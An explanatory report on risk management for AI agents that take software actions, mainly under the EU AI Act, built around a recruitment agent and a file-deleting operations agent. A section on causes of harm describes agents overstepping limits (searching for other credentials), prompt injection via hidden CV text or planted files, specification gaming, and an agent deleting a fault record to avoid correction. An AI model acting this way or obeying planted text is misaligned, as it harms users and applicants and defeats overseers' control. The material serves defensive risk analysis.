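# Risk management systems for AI agents that take actions in software

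## Agents that act in software and the idea of a risk management system

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning steps and carrying them out through software tools. When someone asks it to file a travel claim or repair a failing program, it reads files, runs commands, fills in forms or sends messages until it finishes or needs an answer. Each of these operations is an action, which programmers also call a "tool call". A risk management system is the standing set of procedures, people and records that an organisation uses to work out what harm a product could do, reduce that harm, and monitor the product once customers have it. The idea comes from the engineering of physical products such as machinery and medical devices. It fits agents a little awkwardly because an agent chooses its next step according to what it has just read, whereas a machine press repeats a movement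 that its designers know in advance.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's regulator for information and media technology, reports no consensus on the definition of "agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), by Nannini, Smith and colleagues, points out that the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, does not define the word. The competing definitions still overlap heavily, since they describe a system that plans and acts over several steps with little human involvement between them.

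### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or send an email itself. Florida Atlantic University's teaching page *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* states, "The model never runs anything." The model emits a request, and other software, which engineers call the harness, carries it out. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines the harness as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, uses tools, keeps track of its work and produces effects outside itself.

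*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent, works. The harness first assembles a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions, a list of available tools and a note of the agent's working folder, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The loop repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call.

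One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls. The closing message ("I added the file you asked for") is often the least important output, since the product is the set of changed files on the machine. A model can read only so much text at once, so when the record of a long task grows past a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Later steps may therefore rely on a summary of the earlier ones and of any limits the user set at the start.

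Most safeguards act between the model's request and its execution. The harness can refuse the request or run the command inside a sandbox, an enclosed environment that technically limits which files, networks and programs the agent can reach. It can also show a permission prompt, which pauses the agent so that a person can approve or refuse the action. But a harness controls only what passes through it. In Codex CLI, according to Bolin, the sandbox covers the built-in tool for running commands, while tools that the user connects from outside servers must enforce their own limits.

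The risk therefore depends on more than the model. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into model, harness, tools and environment, and warns that a loose setting in the harness, tools or environment can undo the model's good training. The same agent can reach different data and do different damage on a laptop inside a company network than on a private phone.

### How an agent differs from a chatbot

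When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, a person usually has to act on it before it causes harm, and may notice the error first. An agent takes the action itself. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the US standards institute NIST asked industry for advice on systems whose actions affect "external state", meaning persistent changes outside the agent itself. The request leaves out chatbots that do not act on their own. Deleting a folder or sending an email, for example, changes external state, and the change remains after the conversation ends.

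Longer sequences of actions also add risk, because each step relies on the results of earlier ones and an early error can grow. IMDA gives the example of a supply-chain agent that makes up an inventory figure, causing later steps to order far too much or far too little stock. Agents also work so fast that a supervisor may not notice a bad step until several more have followed.

An agent can also delegate parts of its task to other agents, which may work in a fixed order, under one supervising agent, or as a group whose members pass work among themselves. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a summary of work by an OECD expert group, reserves the term "agentic AI" for such coordinated systems. Delegation makes it harder to tell who authorised what. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of a safeguard for the company's programming agent, notes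 that a subordinate agent receives its instructions where a user's message would normally be. Every task it gets therefore looks as though a user had approved it, even when the delegating agent made the task up.

How much these differences matter depends on two properties that IMDA distinguishes. Action-space is the range of things an agent can do, given its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how freely it chooses among them. An agent that can search any file to diagnose a fault, but cannot change one, has much autonomy and a small action-space. An agent that can browse the web and edit files, but must ask before each step, has a larger action-space and little autonomy. A designer can reduce risk by limiting either property, but each limit makes the agent less useful in a different way. The first agent cannot fix the fault it finds, and the second needs a person available to approve each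 step.

### Two running examples

The recruitment agent works for an employer with several hundred applications for one post. It reads the CVs, ranks the candidates, records their scores in the company's applicant database, and emails a rejection to everyone below a cut-off. Nannini and colleagues list similar actions for agents in recruitment, which the EU AI Act classes as high-risk. The agent described here has no human checkpoint unless someone adds one. By contrast, X0PA, a recruitment software company that IMDA describes, has a person decide on the shortlist and the final selection.

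An engineer asks the operations agent to free up space by deleting old test files from shared cloud storage. Some folders with "test" in their names hold data that another team still needs, but the agent can't tell this from the names.

The two agents differ in who bears the harm. A wrong deletion hurts colleagues, who can complain to the engineer the same day, while a wrong rejection hurts an applicant who never chose to deal with an agent and may never learn that one was involved. Their mistakes also differ in how easily they can be undone. The employer can overwrite a score in a database but cannot unsend an email, and whether the engineer can recover a deleted file depends on the backups.

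### Hazard, risk and residual risk

Safety engineers use a few everyday words in a strict sense. The standard reference is ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the two main international standards bodies for people who draft product standards. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the harm's probability and its severity. Residual risk is what remains after all measures to reduce risk are in place.

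For the operations agent, the hazard is its power to delete files in shared storage. The agent has that power whether or not anything goes wrong, so people need to assess the risk to judge how worried to be. The guide breaks the probability of harm into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. Here the exposure comes from colleagues keeping live data in the same storage, the hazardous event is the deletion of such data, and a backup limits the harm.

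Some invented figures show how the terms relate. Suppose the agent makes 200 deletions a month, and one in 500 removes a folder that a colleague still needs. That makes about five wrong deletions a year. The company then changes the storage so that deleted files stay recoverable for thirty days, and colleagues notice nine in ten of the losses within that time. The agent still makes as many mistakes, but only about one every two years causes a permanent loss. This remaining risk of permanent loss is the residual risk.

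People have to judge, rather than calculate, whether one loss every two years is acceptable. ISO/IEC define tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society". Losing old test files that often is probably acceptable, but losing payroll records that often probably isn't.

The ISO/IEC guide defines harm as injury or damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. An applicant whom an agent wrongly rejects has not obviously suffered any of these. OPSS's *Risk Lexicon* (2021), from the British product safety regulator, defines harm more broadly, to include economic loss, social and psychological effects, and even the failure to deliver a benefit. A risk assessment of the recruitment agent needs this broader definition, because under the narrow one an assessor could follow the whole procedure correctly and find almost nothing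 to manage.

### The cycle of risk management

The procedure in ISO/IEC's guide begins by identifying who will use the product and who else it affects. The assessor then identifies the intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that the supplier did not intend but that ordinary human behaviour makes predictable, such as an engineer approving a deletion without reading the list of files. Next, the assessor identifies each hazard, estimates the risk, and judges whether it is tolerable. If it is not, the assessor reduces the risk and repeats the assessment.

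Measures have a fixed order of priority:

1. Inherently safe design, which removes the hazard or reduces the risk by changing the product itself. The operations agent could receive access to a single folder, or a tool that moves files to a recoverable bin in place of one that erases them.
2. Guards and protective devices. For agents, these include the permission prompt and the permission checker, a separate model or program that approves or blocks actions in place of a person.
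3. Information for users, such as a warning to check folder names before starting.

The order is based on how reliable each measure is. Even well-designed guards can fail, and people ignore instructions, but a property of the product itself tends to keep working. IMDA similarly considers blocking a tool more robust than instructing the model not to use it, especially for higher-risk actions. In this respect, a written instruction to a model resembles a warning label, because it works only when the model follows it.

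According to the guide, drafters should watch for new risks that a measure creates. For example, the recoverable bin protects colleagues from a wrong deletion, but any personal data that somebody deleted on purpose also stays there for thirty more days.

The guide uses "safe" to mean only that people are protected from *recognised* hazards that are likely to cause harm. A competent team can list most of a toaster's hazards before launch, but the list is much harder to complete for an agent that assembles its own sequence of commands. If nobody lists a hazard, nobody estimates its risk or takes measures against it. This is the main reason monitoring matters more for agents than for most products. IMDA recommends a gradual rollout with continuous monitoring because testing cannot cover every outcome, and it treats an anomaly in use as a reason to reassess the risks.

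### Four reasons for a harmful action

Identifying hazards also means asking why an agent would do something harmful at all. Anthropic's engineers give four reasons.

The first reason is overeager behaviour, in which the agent works towards the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve of. In one case from the company's internal log, an agent met a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials it might use. This behaviour is hard to catch because each step looks like sensible problem-solving. The second is an honest mistake, in which the agent misjudges the consequences of its actions, for example by treating a shared resource as one that exists only for testing. The third is prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in a file, web page or tool output so that the agent follows them instead of the user's. The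 last is misalignment, in which the model pursues a goal of its own.

| Cause | Recruitment agent | Operations agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goes further than the user wanted | Rejects applicants for this post and also withdraws their applications for other posts | Deletes a second folder because it stood in the way of the clean-up |
| Honest mistake about consequences | Gives a low score after misreading an unusual career path | Deletes "test" data that another team still needs |
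| Planted instructions | Gives top marks to a CV whose hidden text demands them | Copies files to an outside address because a text file in the storage said to |
| Goals of its own | Favours candidates whom recruiters approve quickly, because its training rewarded approval | Deletes the record of an earlier fault to avoid correction |

The evidence for the fourth row is the least settled. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not see misaligned goals in practice, though it evaluates every model for them before release. That statement predates its published assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. NIST defines the category more broadly, and perhaps more usefully, to include models that no attacker has tampered with but that engage in "specification gaming", which means meeting the literal measure of a task while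 missing its purpose. The recruitment agent that seeks quick approvals would fall into this category even if it had no secret plan.

Anthropic's engineers add that the defence in all four cases is to block the action. This is right at the moment of execution, since a wrong deletion does the same harm whatever led to it, but the cause matters a good deal in the rest of the cycle. A clarifying question to the user can prevent overreach, but it does little against an attacker's text. The cause matters even more when estimating likelihood. Past use is a fair guide to how often an agent makes honest mistakes, as long as the tasks stay similar, but a poor guide to prompt injection, because an attacker chooses the moment and the target. A company that has seen no attacks may not have been an attractive target yet.

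## What the law requires of those who build and use agents

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has no category for agents. It sorts AI systems mainly by the use their makers intend. It bans a few uses and places its heaviest requirements on systems it classifies as high-risk, while most other systems face light requirements or none. Two companies can therefore face very different rules for the same agent if one uses it to choose staff and the other uses it to organize files.

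The Act now mentions "Agentic AI", but only in a list of codes for the kinds of technology that an outside inspection body is competent to assess. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, added these codes. One covers emerging technologies not covered by the other codes, including agentic AI. The list does not define the term or create any duty for anyone who builds or uses an agent.

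### How an agent becomes high-risk

The European Commission's *Article 6* page reproduces the test for high-risk systems, which has two routes. The first covers products regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An agent is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires a third-party assessment. The second covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, in areas such as education, policing, credit and employment. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives exam scoring, credit scoring and CV-sorting software as examples.

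Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider intends, as described in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is whoever develops the system and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. The deployer is whoever uses it under their own authority in a professional capacity. Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, points out that the provider must assess the intended use before launch, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it.

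The result of this test does not depend on an agent's action-space or autonomy, the two properties that IMDA uses to gauge its risk. A simple program that can only score CVs is high-risk, but permission to erase a company's entire storage does not by itself make an agent high-risk.

Article 6(3) exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk under Annex III, if they pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a human has already completed, detect patterns in past human decisions without replacing them, or do preparatory work for a later assessment. A provider who relies on this exemption must document the reasoning before launch and register the system. A system that profiles people cannot be exempt.

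### Applying the test to the two agents

The recruitment agent is high-risk. Point 4(a) of Annex III covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, and the European Commission's *Employment* page lists an automated tool for job matching and ranking as an example. The exemption for systems that only prepare a human decision does not apply, because this agent sends rejections as well as ranking candidates. The European Commission rules out the exemption for a similar system, which recommends candidates to employers, because the recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see. Scoring people's suitability from their personal data is also profiling, which would rule out the exemption on its own.

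Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, reports that human involvement has no effect on classification under the Commission's draft guidelines, so having a recruiter confirm each rejection would not help either. X0PA's software leaves the shortlist and final selection to a person, but if the company sold it in the EU, it would fall in the same class as the agent that rejects people on its own. Human oversight is a duty that follows from the classification.

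The operations agent is usually not high-risk under the Act. The nearest entry in Annex III covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A clean-up tool for shared storage is not a safety component in any ordinary sense. The Act's preamble gives the fire alarm controls of a cloud computing centre as an example of a safety component, and it excludes components that serve only cybersecurity. The 2026 amendment narrowed the term further by excluding systems used only for automation, convenience or efficiency in matters unrelated to safety.

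Despite that exclusion, a system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. If an electricity company let the operations agent manage files that its control room depends on, the agent could therefore become a high-risk system, even though its software and task description had not changed.

The Act requires very little of those who run the operations agent in an ordinary company. Article 4 requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but since the amendment they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level. The Act contains no duty to keep backups, limit the agent's permissions or log what it deletes. It leaves these protections against destructive commands out because it regulates AI by intended use.

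### Agents without a single purpose

Many commercial agents do not fit either example, since the same office agent can book travel and sort job applications. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify such a system as high-risk if the provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, because its intended purpose then includes those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the sales page shows the agent ranking job candidates.

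The guidelines were still a draft in May 2026, and even a final version would not bind the Court of Justice, which has final authority to interpret the Act. If the final version keeps the paragraph, the provider of a general office agent can either exclude recruitment, credit scoring and the other high-risk uses in every document, which is far cheaper, or meet the full set of requirements.

Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) notes that foreseeable misuse is not in itself part of the intended purpose. An employer's use of an office agent to rank job applicants is therefore an intended use if the provider said nothing about it, but misuse if the provider consistently ruled it out. The distinction can look artificial because the risk to the applicant is the same in both cases.

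A provider cannot avoid the high-risk classification by dividing the work among several agents, such as one that extracts facts from CVs, a second that scores them and a third that sends the emails. The law firm Freshfields explains that the draft guidelines treat such an arrangement as a single system, including when the agents coordinate through linked actions. A component may be excluded only if it is truly separable, does purely procedural or preparatory work and contributes nothing to the high-risk purpose. An agent that books interview rooms might qualify, but the one that extracts facts from CVs almost certainly would not, because its errors affect the scores.

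### Who carries the duties

The provider of a high-risk system has most of the legal duties, and the deployer has fewer. An employer that builds the recruitment agent for its own use is both provider and deployer, while one that buys it from a vendor is normally only the deployer.

An employer can become a provider without writing any code. Under Article 25, someone other than the original provider becomes the provider if they put their own name on a high-risk system, make a substantial modification to it, or change the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The last case is the most likely with agents. An employer who writes a paragraph instructing a general office agent to rank job applicants has changed its purpose, and must now meet all the requirements that Article 9 and the neighbouring articles place on providers.

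In that situation, the 2026 amendment requires the original provider to supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. This obligation doesn't apply if the provider clearly specified that the system must not be turned into a high-risk one. An employer who ignores such a clause takes on all the duties but has no right to the information needed to meet them. It is hard to see how that employer could comply without choosing another product.

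Providers also depend on suppliers, since an agent may use one company's model and several other companies' tools. The amended Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and each supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs. Suppliers who publish free, open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. A provider who connects the recruitment agent to a free, open-source email tool therefore has to examine that tool without any promise of help from its publisher.

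### Article 9 step by step

Article 9 of the Act requires a risk management system. The European Commission's *Article 9* page describes a continuous process that the provider documents, reviews and updates throughout the system's life. This process follows much the same cycle as the ISO/IEC guide, with a few differences that matter for agents.

The provider first identifies and analyses the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. Fundamental rights include protection against discrimination, so a wrongful rejection counts here, although it barely fits ISO/IEC's definition of harm. The list omits damage to a company's own data. Even if the operations agent were high-risk, the loss of a colleague's files would matter under Article 9 only if it led to harm to a person's health, safety or rights.

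Next, the provider estimates and evaluates the risks, now including those that arise under reasonably foreseeable misuse. The Act defines such misuse to include predictable human behaviour and interaction with other AI systems. For example, a recruiter might set the cut-off score according to how many interviews fit into the week, or an applicant's own AI agent might rewrite the same CV fifty times to see which version scores best.

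The provider must then evaluate other risks that emerge from data collected after launch. For example, it might find from monthly figures that the agent unexpectedly marks down applicants who describe military service in unfamiliar terms. This step partly answers the objection that nobody can list an agent's hazards in advance, but only if the data reach the provider and somebody looks at them.

Finally, the provider adopts appropriate and targeted measures. Article 9(2) ties these measures to the risks from the first step, which mentions only intended use, but Article 9(5) requires the provider to reduce the risks it has identified and evaluated throughout the process. The broader reading makes more sense, because evaluating misuse would have little point if the provider then did nothing about it.

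Article 9(3) limits these requirements to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through development, design or adequate technical information. If an employer decides to interview only graduates of two universities, the agent's provider does not have to address that. Article 9 still covers prompt injection, which nobody can fully prevent, because a provider can mitigate it by restricting what the agent may do after reading a CV.

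#### The order of measures and what may remain

Like the ISO/IEC guide, Article 9(5) puts design first. The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as technically feasible. Control measures for risks that the provider cannot eliminate come next, followed by information and, where appropriate, training for deployers. The provider of the recruitment agent might begin by removing the agent's ability to send rejections. If the product has to send them, a delay that lets a recruiter cancel a batch would be a control measure, and a warning in the manual would be the last resort.

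The provider must also consider how the measures work together and what knowledge and training to expect of the deployer. For example, a control that only a data scientist can interpret is of little use to a company with a single recruiter. Article 9(9) also requires the provider to consider whether the system is likely to affect people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. This would clearly be relevant to an agent that screens applicants for apprenticeships.

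The remaining risk has to be acceptable both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Suppose the recruitment agent handles 400 applications, and each of three hazards (unusual career paths, badly scanned documents and hidden text in rival CVs) causes two wrongful rejections. A team that examined the hazards separately might accept each of them, but it also has to decide whether six wrongful rejections in total are acceptable.

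The Act sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk, and its phrase "is judged to be acceptable" doesn't specify who judges. In practice the provider does, because most high-risk uses in Annex III, including recruitment, need no outside inspection before launch. An authority can question the judgement later, but the job applicants who bear the risk have no role in the process.

#### Testing against thresholds

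The provider must test the system before launch, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set beforehand. A team that sets the threshold after seeing a 3% error rate will be tempted to decide that 3% is acceptable. The Act lets the provider choose the metrics and thresholds, as long as they suit the intended purpose.

A stricter threshold takes more test cases to verify. Suppose the provider decides that the agent may wrongly reject at most 1% of suitable applicants. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no wrongful rejection in *n* independent test cases is 0.99 to the power of *n*. With 50 cases this is about 60%, so a clean result would be weak evidence that the true rate is below 1%. The chance falls below 5% at about 300 cases. For a threshold of one in 10,000, which might suit an action that nobody can undo, the provider would need about 30,000 cases without a wrongful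 rejection.

These figures also hold only if the test cases resemble real use. That is a reasonable assumption for CV layouts but not for attacks, because attackers look for cases the testers left out.

### Logs, oversight and security

Three further articles specify what the provider must build into the product. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people recognise when the system presents a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, and must support monitoring by both provider and deployer.

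The article lists specific fields, such as the start and end time of each use, only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. The provider of the recruitment agent must therefore decide which events to log. The final score alone would probably not be enough to trace a wrongful rejection to the page of the CV that the agent misread. Providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If an applicant first suspects discrimination in the seventh month, the logs may already have been deleted.

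Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider can build oversight measures into the product, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy, so what the provider has to do depends partly on how autonomous the system is.

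The provider must enable the people in charge of oversight to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
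- intervene or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

The list does not require a person to approve every action. Possible measures include a permission prompt before each email or, if decisions are reversible, a daily review with the power to reverse them. Only remote biometric identification has a stricter rule, under which two people must normally verify a match before the deployer acts on it.

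Reversing an agent's actions or stopping it partway through a task can be difficult. A recruiter cannot take back a rejection email, and if someone stops the agent after it has rejected 60 of 200 applicants, it is unclear what a "safe state" would be. The agent may have updated the database for some applicants and emailed others, so the records no longer match what applicants have been told. A provider who takes the phrase seriously would design the agent to complete or undo each applicant's case before it halts.

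Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, and the provider must state accuracy levels in the instructions. Robustness means coping as well as possible with errors and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, including those that arise from interacting with people and other systems. Cybersecurity means resilience against outsiders who try to alter the system's use, output or performance, for example by poisoning training data or supplying inputs that make a model err. A CV whose hidden text demands top marks fits that description, though the article does not mention prompt injection by name.

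Under the amendment, a high-risk system that also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it satisfies the conditions in that law. This does not apply to the article's accuracy and robustness requirements.

### What happens once the agent is in use

Article 26 contains most of the deployer's duties. An employer that buys the recruitment agent must use it according to the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the employer controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the agent's purpose. Before using the agent at work, the employer must tell workers' representatives and affected workers. The employer must also inform applicants, since the agent makes or helps make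 decisions about them.

The deployer must monitor the system too. If it has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may present a risk, it must inform the provider and the authority and suspend use. The authority that the oversight duty requires an overseer to have should therefore include the power to halt the agent. For example, a junior recruiter who notices a pattern of odd rejections but needs three signatures to halt the agent is a poor choice of overseer.

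Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check whether it still meets the requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. This provision suits agents well, although the drafters had no category for them. The provider must include a written monitoring plan in the technical documentation. Under the amended article, the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template, three months before the first high-risk duties begin.

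However, the deployer has much of the relevant information. The provider of the recruitment agent may never learn whether the people the agent rejected would have done well, and neither will the employer, because nobody hired them. Monitoring can reveal differences in rejection rates between groups of applicants much more easily than individual mistakes.

Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents. These include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. An agent that systematically rejected older applicants would probably fall into the last group. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood it did, and normally no later than 15 days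 after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure.

After an incident, the provider must investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This may delay software engineers, who usually want to patch a faulty agent within the hour. They can probably switch it off at once, but they should preserve the faulty version, including its instructions and tool settings, before replacing it.

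The report normally goes to a national authority. If the same company or group of companies develops both the agent and the general-purpose model inside it, the amendment makes the supervisor the AI Office, a body within the European Commission, with some exceptions such as critical infrastructure. OpenAI would report to the AI Office about a recruitment agent it built on its own model, while a small vendor that built one on OpenAI's model would report to the national authority. Employers who merely use either product remain under national supervision.

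### When the duties begin

Many papers from 2026 still give the original Annex III date, 2 August 2026, as the start of the high-risk duties. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Most bans on particular uses | 2 February 2025 |
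| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Most remaining rules | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems under Annex III, including recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The legislators attributed the delay to missing technical standards and national authorities that were not yet fully set up. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and describes the rest as still in development.

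Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, and the amendment did not change that chapter's general application date. But the two articles concern high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply yet. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, therefore gives 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the starting dates for incident reports too.

The law also exempts systems already on the market from the high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly after the relevant date. The preamble to the amendment extends this exemption to new copies of the same type and model. A vendor who launches a recruitment agent in November 2027 and doesn't change its design could keep selling it to private employers without ever meeting Article 9. But vendors regularly replace an agent's model and add tools, so the exemption's value will depend on how large a change counts as significant.

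Once the duties apply, a breach can cost a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Developers of the largest models

Separate laws apply to companies that train the most capable models, regardless of how customers use those models. These laws deal with disasters much larger than anything in either running example.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 describes how providers can meet these duties. Companies that follow its safety chapter write a framework for managing four main risks: help with chemical, biological,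 radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They set in advance the level of risk they will accept and report to the AI Office on each model before release. The code also treats a model's ability to use tools, and the tools it can reach, as possible sources of systemic risk, so its scope includes agents.

The code is unusually specific about who inside a company is responsible for managing risk, while Article 9 has no comparable rule. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sets out four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The company must describe in its framework who holds each responsibility and give them enough staff, money, information and computing power. However, European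 Parliament Research points out that following the code does not give a company the legal presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish a report with each new model, and send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a model evading its developer's or user's control, or a serious crime or cyberattack that a model carries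 out without meaningful human oversight.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include one especially relevant to agents, in which a model uses deception to get around its controls or monitoring. The developer must report this even if nobody was harmed, provided it happened outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

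New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and requires a published safety framework, but it allows only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in the trade publication The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same date. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Under the other two state laws, outsiders depend mostly on what developers choose to disclose in their frameworks and reports.

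None of these laws gives an employer much direct protection. The laws may make the underlying model less likely to help with a cyberattack or resist control, but a developer can comply fully while the employer's recruitment agent keeps rejecting the wrong people.

### Other EU laws that an action can trigger

Several older or more general laws apply to an agent's actions, whether or not the agent is high-risk. For the operations agent, these laws matter more than the AI Act.

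The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Its preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The regulation also treats the accidental loss of personal data as a breach, so if the operations agent deletes a folder of customer records, the company may have 72 hours to notify the data protection authority.

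The Cyber Resilience Act makes manufacturers of software and connected devices responsible for security from design to updates. Since September 2026 they have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and most of their other duties under the Act begin in December 2027. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announces practical help for manufacturers of all sizes.

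Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to manage technology risks, control their technology suppliers and report major incidents. If an agent deletes something and takes down a bank's payment system, the bank must handle the outage as it would any other serious one.

The new Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation for a defective product without proving fault. It covers software, including AI, that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Destroyed data count as damage only if nobody used them for professional purposes, so a family could claim for lost photographs, but the engineer's colleagues could not claim for their work files. The rejected applicant could not claim under the directive either, because it does not compensate for discrimination or purely economic loss by themselves.

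## Technical standards and official guidance

Article 9 requires a provider to reduce risk to an acceptable level, but it doesn't specify which tests to run or which records to keep. Technical standards supply much of that detail. They are voluntary, so a provider may meet the law in some other way. Some are harmonised standards, which a recognised European standards body writes at the European Commission's request to support a particular law. Once the Commission has listed a harmonised standard in the *Official Journal*, the EU's gazette, authorities must presume that a system that complies with it also meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

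According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. Suppose an inspector doubts that the vendor of the recruitment agent managed the agent's risks properly. If the vendor followed a harmonised standard on risk management, the inspector has to show that the agent still breaks the law. Otherwise, the vendor has to justify its own method. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, and an annex to each standard matches its clauses to the articles of the Act.

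### How far the standards have got

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write the standards for the AI Act in a joint committee called JTC 21. National standards bodies then comment and vote on each draft during the enquiry stage. After publication, the Commission checks the text against the Act before listing it in the EU's Official Journal. A draft may contain good engineering advice, but following it does not give a provider a presumption of conformity with the Act.

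So far, one standard has completed the whole process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication on 30 July 2026 of EN 18286, a quality management standard that covers a provider's internal procedures. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, the standard has had legal effect since 14 October. The vendor of the recruitment agent can now rely on a presumption of conformity for those procedures, but it still has to defend the risk assessment they produce.

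The other standards that matter most for agents are still drafts, as the prefix "prEN" indicates. Their layout has changed since the January 2026 working drafts, on which Nannini and colleagues based their analysis. In those drafts, prEN 18229-1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight. Part 1 now covers only logging, and human oversight has moved to part 3. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists transparency as part 2. The risk management draft still refers to part 1 by its old title.

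| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | In the *Official Journal* since October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry draft, May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry draft, May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Enquiry draft, 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry draft, May 2026 |
| prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Technical basis for logging | Final draft, spring 2026 |

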